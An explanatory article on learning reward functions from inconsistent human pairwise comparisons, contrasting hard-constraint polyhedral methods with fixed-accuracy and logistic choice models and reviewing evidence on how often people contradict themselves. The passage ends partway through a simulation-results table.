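# Learning rewards from inconsistent human comparisons: hard constraints and probabilistic choice models

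## How a comparison becomes evidence about a reward

Reward learning from comparisons is a family of methods for working out what a person wants from a series of simple choices. A learner (a robot, say, or the program that trains a language model) shows the person two options and asks which is better. From the answers it estimates a reward function, which gives every possible option a number, higher for options the person likes more. It can then search for behaviour that scores well, including behaviour the person never saw. Roboticists have used the approach for driving styles, robot arms and exoskeleton gaits, and AI developers use it to train language models on people's judgements of texts. People do not answer such questions consistently, so every method needs a rule for handling answers that may be wrong.

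Comparisons provide little information, but they are used because richer sources are hard to get. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) points out that people often cannot demonstrate the behaviour they want, such as the motion of a robot arm with many joints, and struggle to assign a numerical reward to a given motion. Even a competent demonstration can mislead. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) cites evidence that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do. Choosing between two finished drives avoids these problems. However, *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) notes that one choice gives at most one bit of information, whereas a demonstration shows what the person would do at every moment of the task.

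### Features, weights and half-spaces

A comparison is a single answer to a question of the form "A or B?", where A and B are options. In robotics, an option is usually a trajectory, the sequence of a robot's states and actions over a period of time. In other settings, it can be a route on a map or a paragraph of text.

The learner works from a short list of numbers that describe each option, its features. For a drive these might be the average speed and the smallest distance to another car. An expert normally picks them in advance. Much of the robotics work then takes the reward to be linear, a weighted sum of the features:

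R(A) = w₁φ₁(A) + w₂φ₂(A) + … = w · φ(A)

The φ's are features, which the learner can compute for any option. The w's are the reward weights, unknown numbers that measure how much each feature counts for this person, so learning the reward means learning w.

A choice between A and B depends only on how their rewards differ. If ψ = φ(A) − φ(B) is the difference between their features and w is the vector of reward weights, the reward gap is w · ψ, and a person who makes no errors picks A exactly when this gap is positive. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) observe in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* that ψ therefore captures all the information the learner can get from a question. Two pairs of trajectories with the same feature difference amount to the same question, even if they look very different on screen.

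If drive A is 2 units faster than drive B but leaves 1 unit less clearance to the next car, the feature difference is (2, −1) and the reward gap is 2w₁ − w₂. Each possible pair of weights is a point on a plane with axes w₁ and w₂, and the gap is zero on the line w₂ = 2w₁. People whose weights lie on one side of that line should prefer A, and people on the other side should prefer B. With three features the line becomes a plane, and with more it becomes a hyperplane. In each case, a question divides the space of weights into two half-spaces, and the answer selects one of them. The region where the selected half-spaces from all the answers overlap is called the feasible set, or version space, and contains the weights that agree with every answer so far.

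No number of comparisons can fully determine w. Doubling all of an error-free person's weights would change none of their answers, so Biyik and colleagues restrict w to vectors of length at most 1. Adding a constant to the reward of every option also has no effect, because it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, so a learned reward can rank options but its zero point is arbitrary.

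In *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2019) studied a version of this problem in which the operator of an industrial site draws traffic rules for robots on a map, such as one-way roads and areas to avoid. The operator will tolerate a broken rule if breaking it saves the robot enough time, and the robot has to learn how much time is enough. The hidden weight of each rule is therefore an amount of time, and for any two routes the boundary between the half-spaces lies where the weights of the extra violations add up to the time they save.

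Cut down to a single weight, the problem is small enough to work by hand. A robot chooses between a quiet route and a fast one, and the quiet route takes longer by an amount t. Let w be the delay that the person would accept for the sake of quiet. Both are in units of ten minutes, and w lies somewhere between 0 and 1. The reward gap, quiet minus fast, is

w − t

With one weight w, the hyperplane is a single point, the threshold t, and the half-spaces are the parts of the line below and above it. A person who makes no errors picks the quiet route when w exceeds t. The robot can set t to any value by offering longer or shorter detours.

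### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A learner that allows for errors must keep both half-spaces and update how plausible different values of w are after each answer. Most of the methods do this with Bayes' rule.

The prior is the plausibility of each value before the first answer. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021), like many other works, starts from a uniform prior, which makes every value in the allowed range equally plausible. In the example of the two routes, w then has a 20% chance of lying between 0.6 and 0.8, the same as for any other interval of that width.

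The likelihood is the probability that a model gives to an answer if certain weights are the true ones. It is really a small theory of the person, and Bıyık calls it the human model. The posterior is the plausibility of each value after the answer. To compute it, the learner multiplies prior by likelihood, value by value, and rescales the results so that they again add up to 1:

posterior(w) ∝ likelihood(answer given w) × prior(w)

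Suppose only two values are possible, w = 0.3 and w = 0.7, each with prior probability one half. The robot offers a detour of t = 0.5, and the person chooses the quiet route. That is the correct choice for someone with w = 0.7 but not for someone with w = 0.3. If the model assumes people choose correctly 80% of the time, the likelihoods are 0.8 and 0.2, and so are the posterior probabilities after rescaling. If the person also chooses the quiet route at t = 0.4, multiplying by the same factors again gives 0.64 and 0.04, which rescale to a 94% probability that w = 0.7. An answer at t = 0.2 would have changed nothing, because under this model both kinds of person choose the quiet route there with the same probability.

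The posterior after one answer is the prior for the next, so the final result is the original prior times one likelihood for each answer, in any order. This calculation assumes, as Bıyık states, that each answer depends only on the current question and the person's weights. The assumption fails if the person changes their mind halfway through or tries to stay consistent with earlier answers.

With one weight, a grid of a few hundred values between 0 and 1 is enough to compute the posterior. With many weights, the posterior rarely has a convenient formula, so Biyik and colleagues compute with random samples of w drawn from it. For a single best guess of w, a learner can take the posterior's average or its highest point.

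### Three shapes of likelihood

The methods differ mainly in the likelihood, since the prior and the step of multiplying it by the likelihood are nearly the same in all of them. In the basic versions, the likelihood depends on w only through the reward gap, so each method can be drawn as a curve with the gap on the horizontal axis and the probability that the person picks A on the vertical axis. Hard and soft treatments of an answer are both curves of this kind.

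Under the hard constraint, the probability that a person picks A jumps from 0 to 1 as the gap goes from negative to positive. Multiplying the prior by this likelihood eliminates every weight on the wrong side of the hyperplane and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged, so a uniform prior gives a uniform posterior over the feasible set.

The fixed-accuracy model assumes that a person chooses the route with the higher reward with a constant probability p, between one half and 1. The probability of choosing a given route therefore jumps from 1 − p to p when its reward passes that of the alternative, whereas under a hard constraint it jumps from 0 to 1. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) compare the two models in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* and recover the hard constraint by setting p = 1. They call the fixed-accuracy model very simple, since a person who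 follows it is as likely to choose wrongly between two almost identical routes as between two very different ones.

The logistic choice model, also known as the Bradley–Terry model, replaces the step with a smooth S-shaped curve:

probability of picking A = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap))

When the gap is zero, the probability of choosing A is one half, and it rises towards 1 as A gets better. The rationality coefficient β sets how steeply it rises. At β = 0 both answers are equally likely whatever the gap, and as β goes to infinity the curve approaches the hard step. Other S-shaped curves also work, and Bıyık uses the cumulative normal distribution in some of his work.

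The table gives the probability of picking A at four reward gaps, with p = 0.8 and β = 10 as illustrative values.

| Likelihood | gap −0.5 | gap −0.1 | gap +0.1 | gap +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed accuracy, p = 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Logistic, β = 10 | 0.007 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.993 |

Researchers also use these models to simulate people when testing a learner. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for robots that learn from preferences, includes several simulated teachers. "Oracle" always prefers the clip with the higher true reward. "Mistake" does the same but reverses 10% of its answers regardless of the gap in reward, which is the fixed-accuracy model with p = 0.9. "Stoc" draws its answers from the logistic curve with β = 1.

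A learner can leave the shape of the accuracy function open. The 2019 method by Wilde and colleagues lets accuracy vary between pairs of routes and requires only that it stay above one half, so it allows both a constant accuracy and a logistic curve.

### Five answers about two routes

Suppose the person's true weight is w = 0.7, so the longest delay they would accept for the quiet route is seven minutes. The robot starts from the uniform prior on 0 to 1 and asks five questions.

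| Threshold t | True gap (0.7 − t) | Error-free answer | Actual answer | Side the answer points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.2 | quiet | fast | w below 0.5 |
| 0.25 | +0.45 | quiet | quiet | w above 0.25 |
| 0.375 | +0.325 | quiet | quiet | w above 0.375 |
| 0.6 | +0.1 | quiet | quiet | w above 0.6 |
| 0.8 | −0.1 | fast | fast | w below 0.8 |

The first answer is false because it contradicts the person's own weight of 0.7. Treating it as a hard constraint removes 0.7 from the feasible set, and no later answer can restore it. A learner that trusts every answer would choose 0.25 and 0.375 as the next two thresholds, since each halves the interval left by the preceding answers.

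The robot doesn't know w, so it can't fill in the second column. Instead, it computes the gap for each candidate value of w and reads the probability off its curve. The second answer, for example, was "quiet" at t = 0.25. If w were 0.2, the gap would be −0.05, and this answer would have probability 0 under the hard constraint, 0.2 under the fixed-accuracy model and 0.38 under the logistic model. If w were 0.9, the gap would be 0.65, and the probabilities would be 1, 0.8 and just under 1. When the answer is "fast", the robot subtracts the curve's value from 1.

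"False" here means that an answer contradicts the model, though the person may have had a good reason for it. Wilde and colleagues list several sources of such answers: people weigh features that the robot does not have, their preferences may not be linear in the features, or they are unsure. The 2019 paper gives the example of a warehouse operator who may want different routes on different weekdays. If the learner has no feature for the day of the week, the operator's answers will seem inconsistent.

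### Networks in place of the weighted sum

Nobody can write down a short list of features that captures what makes one chatbot answer better than another. For texts, and for robots whose designers do not want to choose features by hand, a neural network replaces the weighted sum, taking the option itself as input and outputting a reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard reward model for language models as a language model with a small linear layer on top that outputs a single score. In the robot tasks of Lee and colleagues, the network scores each moment of a clip, and the clip's reward is the sum of these scores.

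As before, one of the same curves, almost always the logistic one, converts the reward gap (the difference between the two scores) into a probability for each answer. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) calls the logistic version, Bradley–Terry, the predominant approach. Training adjusts the network to make the answers people gave as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of the likelihood. An answer to which the network gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the total, and one to which it gave 0.1 adds about 2.3. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

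Training a network usually doesn't produce a posterior, because a network has far too many parameters for the value-by-value multiplication. Bıyık notes that gradient training generally gives a single estimate of the reward, without showing how many other reward functions would have explained the answers about as well. *From Approximation to Emergence* defends the logistic model as a tractable likelihood for comparisons and a local approximation to a more complicated process of human feedback, without claiming that human values are literally logistic.

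## How inconsistent human comparisons are

Whether a learner can treat answers as strict constraints depends on how often people give false ones. Researchers can't count false answers directly because they can't observe a person's true reward weights, so they measure inconsistency in four indirect ways. They ask one person the same question twice. They ask several people the same question and see how often they agree. They look for cycles, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Or they fit a reward to a person's answers and count the answers that contradict it. These measures are easy to confuse, and their results can differ widely for the same people.

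### One person, asked twice

Asking someone the same question twice comes closest to measuring their errors. If a person has stable weights and independently errs with probability e each time, their two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e), because they differ only when exactly one is wrong. A person who errs 20% of the time would contradict themselves on 32% of repeats. This method misses errors that a person makes both times, and it counts a change of mind as an error.

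In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They described each patient by a few features, such as the years of life a transplant would add. In the larger of two experiments, they analysed answers from 52 people, who saw the same six pairs twice in each of up to ten sessions, mixed in with other pairs. Almost everyone chose the same patient in three of the six pairs, while the other three divided the participants. Only 5 of the 52 people answered all six pairs the same way every time. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study with 404 people over three to five sessions.

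There is less evidence for comparisons of AI-written texts. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions, where one answer in each pair drew on stored personal information. Ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later. They could also choose "about the same", so some of the changed judgments may be moves to a tie rather than reversals.

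Economists have similar data. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, each subject repeated one choice between options that earlier questions had shown to be almost equally attractive to them. The paper describes reversal rates of up to one third as common in its field.

The last column of the table shows these results as an error rate per answer. For the kidney studies, this is the share of answers that differed from the person's usual answer. For questions asked only twice, it comes from the formula above.

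| Study and type of question | Result | Error rate per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Boerstler and colleagues, easy pairs | 99.0–99.6% usual answer | 0.4–1% |
| Boerstler and colleagues, divisive pairs | 86–88% usual answer | 12–14% |
| Keswani and colleagues, all six repeated pairs | 80–94% usual answer | 6–20% |
| *Experience and rationality under risk*, near-ties | 70.8% same twice | 18% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, all pairs | 68.0% same twice | 20% |
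| The same, first answer "much better" | 73.9% same twice | 15% |
| The same, first answer "slightly better" | 58.6% same twice | 29% |

*Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents* reports a lower match rate of 57.9% for answers to a repeated question. However, respondents could opt out as a third option, and the formula does not apply to three options.

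### Several people, asked once

Language model developers seldom ask the same annotator (a person who labels data) a question more than once, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. Developers usually ask several annotators once each and report how often the annotators agree.

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts made the same choice 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. They agreed more about law and science than about the arts and daily life. The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound for any model trained on these labels, which seems too low. Suppose that, for every pair, 83% of experts would pick the same report. Two random experts would then agree about 72% of the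 time, but a model that always picked the majority's choice would match 83% of the labels.

Other recent agreement rates are hard to compare with this one because the tasks differ. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, three annotators chose among four labels. All three agreed on 39.18% of the samples and two of the three on another 52.54%, but four labels leave more room for disagreement than two. In *TaP* (2025), agreement between human annotators was close to 80% on 300 samples, above the 60–75% reported in earlier work.

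Some of the highest published agreement figures come from data that had already been cleaned. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues collected three to five judgements on each of more than 40,000 pairs of chatbot answers, on a scale from one answer being much better to the other being much better. They kept only the three judgements that agreed most on each pair, dropped pairs on which even those three were far apart, and then calculated a weighted kappa of 0.890. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and the weighted version penalises large disagreements most. For an older dataset of quality ratings, *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports a kappa for helpfulness of 0.465 before similar steps and 0.706 after them. In MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, *Diverging Preferences* (2024)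 found a weighted kappa of only 0.268, with annotators diverging on about 39% of the pairs.

### Cycles and fitted rewards

No reward function can rank A over B, B over C and C over A, so if a person's answers form such a cycle, at least one of them is false. Researchers rarely look for cycles. Johnson, Yang and Reed, in *The Internal Validity of Discrete Choice Experiment Data*, examined more than fifty data sets from surveys that ask people to choose between described options. Only three included a test for cycles, and nobody failed it. People failed the repeated-question test most often.

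Errors can be common even when cycles are rare, because most errors don't create a cycle. Suppose someone's true ranking is A over B over C, and they err on 20% of comparisons. If they compare all three pairs, there is a 49% chance that at least one answer is false, but a 16% chance that the answers form a cycle. In the other cases with errors, the answers form a consistent but incorrect ranking.

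A stricter test is whether any linear reward weights reproduce all of a person's answers, meaning that the feasible set is not empty. *Possible design-induced artifacts associated with designs for discrete choice experiments* (Ribeiro, Carson and colleagues, 2016) works through a case with four products that differ on two features. The six comparisons allow 64 patterns of answers, of which 24 contain no cycle but only 8 fit any linear weights. The paper also applies the test to surveys about carbon taxes, solar panels, flights and pizza. Fewer people passed when they answered more questions, so a high pass rate may only mean that the survey was short.

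Pooled answers can form a cycle even if nobody contradicts themselves. In an example from *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), three types of annotator each have a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences between pairs of options form a cycle. This is the Condorcet paradox, and it means that a single reward fitted to the whole group can't match every majority preference.

The fourth measure, departure from a fitted reward, mixes a person's errors with the model's. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each participant, and these models predicted 91% and 89% of choices in the two experiments. Some of the mispredicted choices were not human error. To gauge how many, the researchers simulated people who followed a fixed rule and never erred. Two models trained on different portions of one simulated person's answers made the same prediction for only 88–89%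 of all possible pairs. For real participants, predictions from different sessions' models matched on 80–81%. Fitting a model to too few answers could therefore account for more than half of the apparent change between sessions.

People's choices also depart from the criteria they say they use. Keswani and colleagues asked the participants who finished all five sessions to score how much each feature influenced their decisions, then compared these scores with each feature's importance in models fitted to the choices. The mismatch was largest among the people whose answers were most stable. Their choices depended on a few features, but they scored more features as important. The statistical evidence for this difference is borderline, and the difference did not appear when people ranked the features instead of scoring them.

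### Near-ties and lapses

Most of the evidence favours the logistic model, in which errors are concentrated at small reward gaps, over the fixed-accuracy model, in which they are equally likely at any gap. In the larger kidney experiment of 2024, errors were about twenty times as frequent on the divisive pairs as on the easy ones. Within the divisive pairs, participants gave less stable answers when their own fitted weights made the two patients nearly equal (the rank correlation between stability and gap size was 0.54). Complexity alone does not explain this, since participants gave their usual answer 99% of the time on one easy pair that differed on all five features. Haste does not explain it either, since participants took longer when they departed from their usual choice (on one pair, an average of 13.7 seconds against 9.1).

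The fitted weights come partly from the same answers whose stability is in question, which risks circularity. Keswani and colleagues avoided this by fitting each person's weights only to the other pairs, and they still found more contradictions where the gap was small. Similarly, in the repeated text comparisons, people stuck to "much better" more often than to "slightly better", but with 46 and 29 comparisons in the two groups, that difference could be due to chance.

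A person who follows the logistic model exactly will sometimes contradict themselves. *Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products*, a tutorial on choice surveys, therefore notes that an inconsistent answer to a repeated question does not violate random utility theory, the family of models that includes the logistic one.

People also get easy questions wrong. *Preferences for working in rural clinics among trainee health professionals in Uganda* included a question in which one option was clearly inferior. Between 3% and 8% of the trainees chose it, depending on their profession, although some may have had reasons that the survey did not capture. Keswani and colleagues included attention checks in which one patient would gain no years of life and was certain to reject the kidney. Excluding everyone who failed a check reduced their sample from 1,410 to 1,227. Boerstler and colleagues discarded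 every session with a failed check, so the 99% stability on easy pairs in the earlier kidney experiment also comes from a screened sample.

Inattention is probably not the only cause of errors on easy items. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores that individual annotators gave to nearly identical items, and in one dataset 19.9% of these pairs differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Such inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks, and the researchers suspect that people often have no real opinion about such content and answer anyway. However, their data are ratings, and people can change how they use a 100-point scale without changing their mind about which of two texts is better.

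In *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks*, Jonker, Roudijk and Maas found that repeated questions and questions with one clearly better option are both unreliable ways to detect careless respondents. A statistical test on all of a person's answers did better in almost every scenario.

Neither of the two simple curves fits all of this evidence. A fixed-accuracy model with p = 0.8 predicts 20% errors on the easiest questions, well above the 1–8% that these studies found. A logistic model with β = 10 assigns a reasonable 12% probability to the wrong answer in the two-route example, where the gap was 0.2. But it predicts fewer than 1% errors at a gap of 0.5 and practically none at larger gaps, so it cannot account for lapses. A logistic curve that levels off a few percentage points short of 0 and 1 would match the evidence better than either.

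### Swapped choices

All of these measurements assume that an answer at least records what the person preferred at that moment. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly people hold these preferences. The experiment adapts a procedure from psychology in which researchers secretly swap the photograph of a face someone has just chosen for the one they rejected. Most people do not notice the swap, a phenomenon called choice blindness.

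Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid participants. Each of them compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences. After some of the choices, a new page showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked the person to justify the choice. On four of the 20 trials, that page showed the response the person had rejected. The response had no A or B label, and the other response was no longer on screen.

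Participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps (9.0%), and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. In 42 cases, they justified the swapped text with details found only in that text. One participant praised the accuracy of a response they had just rejected, although it contained factual errors. In 69 cases, however, the justification matched the response they had originally chosen, so they retained some trace of their first choice even when they didn't object to the swap. Language models sorted the justifications into these categories, with manual checks.

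The 91% of missed swaps shows that people often fail to recognise their own choice a moment later, when the page misreports it and they have nothing to compare it with. This is not an error rate, because someone could miss the swap and still choose the same response every time they saw both. Wu did not ask participants the same question again, and leaves that test to future work. The result does mean that a fluent justification, or the absence of a complaint, is poor evidence that an answer reflects a settled preference. Wu's participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with the 63% agreement between researchers and annotators that the dataset's creators reported in 2022. Another experiment in the paper, in which Wu reversed labels in reward models' training data, measures how errors affect the models, not how often people make them.

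### From inconsistency to an error rate

The evidence suggests that one attentive person errs on about 1% of easy questions, 10–20% of questions with real trade-offs, and perhaps 30% of the closest calls. When people aren't screened for attention, lapses probably raise the error rate on easy questions to 3–8%. For comparisons of AI-written texts, the best available guess is an overall error rate of about 20%, but it is based on data from ten people.

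Annotators can disagree without any of them making an error, so the disagreement between them doesn't measure one person's error rate. Suppose one traveller would accept a delay of three minutes for the quiet route and another would accept seven. They will disagree about every detour that adds between three and seven minutes, which is 40% of the range from zero to ten, though neither has made an error. Similarly, participants split 52.9% to 47.1% between the two patients in one of the kidney pairs, so two people picked at random would have agreed only about half the time. Individually, participants gave their own usual answer 86.4% of the time.

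## Hard feasible sets and how one false answer breaks them

If people never gave false answers, a learner could safely delete every reward function that contradicts an answer and keep the rest. Market researchers turned this idea into a complete questioning procedure in the early 2000s, and decision analysts still publish new versions of it. The procedure is fast and needs no model of human error. But at the error rates people show on questions with real trade-offs, it will usually delete the true reward within a few dozen answers, and the learner may never detect the mistake.

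### Cutting a polyhedron

The learner starts from a bounded region with flat faces, such as all non-negative weights that add up to 100. Each answer restricts the feasible set to one half-space, which can add a face, so the set remains a polyhedron. Wilde and colleagues note that it is also convex. If two sets of weights are consistent with an answer, so is any mixture of them, because the reward gap is linear in the weights.

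The best-known procedure comes from Toubia, Hauser and Simester (2004), in *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*. Choice-based conjoint analysis is a type of survey in which consumers choose between products described by a few features, and the analyst works out how much each feature is worth to them. After each answer, the procedure goes through three steps:

1. Find the analytic centre of the feasible set, the point whose distances to the faces have the largest product. This is the current estimate of the weights.
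2. Find the longest axis of the set, the direction in which the weights are least certain. An exact search would take too long with many features, so the procedure fits an ellipsoid around the centre and uses its longest axis. The two points where this axis meets the boundary represent two people with very different tastes.
3. For each of these two people, find the product they would like best, under a budget that makes both products about equally good for someone at the centre. The two products form the next question.

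The new question's hyperplane then passes close to the centre of the feasible set and cuts across its longest axis, so both answers are about equally likely and neither leaves a long, thin set. With a single weight, the procedure is bisection, and the robot offers a detour at the midpoint of the remaining interval.

### What halving achieves

If all the weights in the feasible set are equally plausible, a comparison that cuts the set in half yields one bit of information, the maximum for a comparison. Twenty such cuts reduce the set to about a millionth of its original volume. A cut that splits the set 90/10 leaves 82% of it on average.

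Cuts that divide a set exactly in half are hard to find in many dimensions, but Grünbaum proved in 1960 that cutting through the centre of mass comes close. As stated in *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024), any such cut of a convex set leaves at most 1 − 1/e of its volume, or about 63%, whatever the number of dimensions. Each answer then gives at least 0.66 bits of information. *From Cutting Planes Algorithms to Compression Schemes and Active Learning* (Louche and Ralaivola, 2015) notes that the exact centre of mass is too hard to compute in practice. Learners therefore use approximations or other centres, to which the 63% bound does not automatically apply.

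Each answer is a linear inequality, so the learner can use linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under such inequalities, to find a point in the set or show that the set is empty. This is fast enough to run between two questions of a web survey.

The main attraction of hard feasible sets is that they always contain the person's true reward, provided the starting set contains it and every answer is true. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves this. A true answer deletes only rewards that conflict with the person's preferences, so it can't delete the true one. The proof also covers neural networks, for which the cuts are curved and the feasible set may not be convex.

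The feasible set can contain the true weights without shrinking toward them. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility*, observe that the 2004 procedure has no proof of convergence even when answers contain no errors. Successive cuts can be nearly parallel, which may leave a set that has almost no volume but is still long. Their variant asks questions in rounds, and the cuts within each round are mutually perpendicular. With five weights that sum to 1, each round of four questions reduces the radius of the smallest ball containing the set by at least 13%. Their proof assumes error-free answers.

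Others have extended the hard method from products to gambles, where the unknown is how much a person values different amounts of money. In *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) cut a polyhedron of possible value curves this way. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) also cuts through the analytic centre.

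### A feasible set without the truth

In the two-route example, the person's true weight is 0.7, but their first answer implies a weight below 0.5. The table shows what happens if the robot treats every answer as a hard constraint and always asks about the midpoint of the remaining range. The first three questions are the same as before, but the next two have thresholds of 0.4375 and 0.469 instead of 0.6 and 0.8.

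| Threshold t | Answer | Feasible set | Estimate (midpoint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | fast (false) | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | quiet (true) | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 0.375 | quiet (true) | 0.375 to 0.5 | 0.4375 |
| 0.4375 | quiet (true) | 0.4375 to 0.5 | 0.469 |
| 0.469 | quiet (true) | 0.469 to 0.5 | 0.484 |

After three answers, the set runs from 0.375 to 0.5. It is consistent with every answer but excludes the true value, 0.7. Each further true answer moves the estimate closer to 0.5, where the false answer cut the set, but can never move it past that point. After ten answers, the interval is about 0.001 wide, which is less than a second of delay, and the robot would take the person's tolerance to be five minutes when it is really seven.

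The same happens when there are many weights. In *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007) describe how a false answer confines the estimate to the wrong side of a cut, so it can get no closer to the true weights than the border. Xie and colleagues prove that, in general, once a strict learner has processed a false answer, no later feasible set contains the true reward.

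The original sequence of five questions fails differently. Its fourth question was t = 0.6, and the person truthfully chose the quiet route. No weight is both below 0.5 and above 0.6, so the feasible set becomes empty. This at least reveals that one or more answers are false, but not which. Removing the first answer leaves the interval from 0.6 to 0.8, while removing the fourth leaves 0.375 to 0.5. A strict method gives no basis for choosing between these repairs, and the second would bring back the wrong set.

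### Why efficient questions hide the error

After the first three answers, a bisecting robot would never ask about t = 0.6, because every weight between 0.375 and 0.5 predicts "fast" there and the question seems redundant. An efficient learner asks only questions on which the surviving weights disagree, so some weights remain whatever the person answers, and the feasible set can never become empty.

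Xie and colleagues build this rule into their method. They keep 16 sampled reward networks that are consistent with the answers so far. With their usual settings, they ask the person to compare two trajectories only if at least five networks score the first higher and at least five score the second higher. This speeds up learning when all the answers are true. But if an earlier false answer has ruled out the true reward function, all 16 networks may agree on a question that could expose the mistake, and the method then discards that question.

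A 2004 field study by Toubia and colleagues shows that a perfect fit can be misleading. A business school wanted to redesign its executive programmes, and 354 potential students each answered 12 questions, choosing among four programmes each time. The analytic centre reproduced 100% of their answers. Toubia and colleagues note that this is "by design", because no answer to these questions can leave the feasible set empty. Random answers would have been fitted just as well. Predicting later answers was no better as a check, because the procedure picks questions whose answers the current estimate can't predict. As intended, the estimates predicted later answers at about the chance rate of one in four.

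An earlier version of the method, from 2003, asked people how strongly they preferred one product to another. Each answer restricts the feasible set more than a half-space would, and after enough questions the set becomes empty.

A learner can make errors easier to detect by asking some questions whose answers it can already predict from earlier ones. In the two-route example, a threshold drawn at random between 0 and 1 has a 20% chance of landing between 0.5 and 0.7, where a true answer contradicts the false one. Ten random questions, answered truthfully, would have an 89% chance of exposing the conflict. Most of them would do little to narrow the interval, so the check would slow learning.

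### The chance that every answer is true

A learner that treats every answer as a hard constraint keeps the true reward in its feasible set only if every answer is true. If each answer is false with probability e, independently of the others, the probability that all n answers are true is (1 − e)ⁿ.

| Error rate per answer | 5 answers | 20 answers | 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
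| 5% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 33% | 1% | 0.001% |

An error rate of 10% is realistic. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) cites evidence that people make the same choice between gambles about 75–85% of the time when asked again. By the formula for repeated questions, that corresponds to an error rate of 8–15% per answer. At a 10% error rate, a strict learner would have about a one-in-eight chance of still having the true reward in its feasible set after twenty answers, and twenty is few for a reward with several features.

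If people err mostly on near-ties, efficient questioning makes a false answer more likely. Suppose the person in the example follows the logistic model with β = 10. As long as the answers are true, bisection asks about thresholds of 0.5, 0.75, 0.625, 0.6875 and 0.719. These approach 0.7, so the questions soon become near-ties. The error probabilities are 12%, 38%, 32%, 47% and 45%, and the chance that all five answers are true is only 11%.

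But most of these errors would do little harm. With one weight, a false answer shifts the final estimate to that question's threshold, provided the later answers are true. The lasting error therefore equals that question's reward gap. Under bisection, early cuts remove the largest pieces of the feasible set, so this gap shrinks from at most 0.5 at the first question to at most 0.25 at the second and 0.03 at the fifth. A false answer to the first question can therefore leave the delay misjudged by up to five minutes, compared with at most 19 seconds for the fifth and less than a second for the tenth.

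A strict learner can thus narrowly exclude the true weight and still choose good routes. A false answer to an early question with a large reward gap is more dangerous. Such errors are rare under the logistic model, but people make them when they lapse on easy questions.

Some applications depend on the whole feasible set, not only its centre. In preference robust optimisation, a planner doesn't know exactly what the person values, so it picks the decision with the best worst case over all the preferences still in the set. One false answer can exclude the person's true preferences from the set, and the worst case then no longer protects them. With the set from 0.375 to 0.5, a robot using this method would treat the fast route as the safe choice at t = 0.6, although the person would prefer the quiet one.

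### Polyhedral questions with accurate and inaccurate respondents

In 2004, Toubia and colleagues used simulated respondents to measure how much false answers degraded their method's performance. Products had four features with four levels each. Each respondent answered 16 questions, choosing one of four products each time according to the logistic model extended to four options.

The study compared polyhedral questions with random questions, a fixed balanced design, and a design tuned to the average respondent in a simulated pretest. It also compared two ways of estimating the weights. The analytic centre treats every answer as a strict constraint, while hierarchical Bayes is a soft method that allows for errors and uses other respondents' answers to improve each person's estimate. The researchers simulated 1,000 people for every combination.

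They varied accuracy by making the weights larger or smaller. If two products differed by one level of one feature, an average respondent would pick the better one 88% of the time in the accurate condition and 58% in the inaccurate one. They also varied how much respondents' tastes differed. The table gives the root mean square error of the estimated weights, where 1 means an error as large as the average weight.

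| Simulated respondents | Estimation | Polyhedral questions | Best other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, similar tastes | analytic centre | 0.571 | 0.824 |
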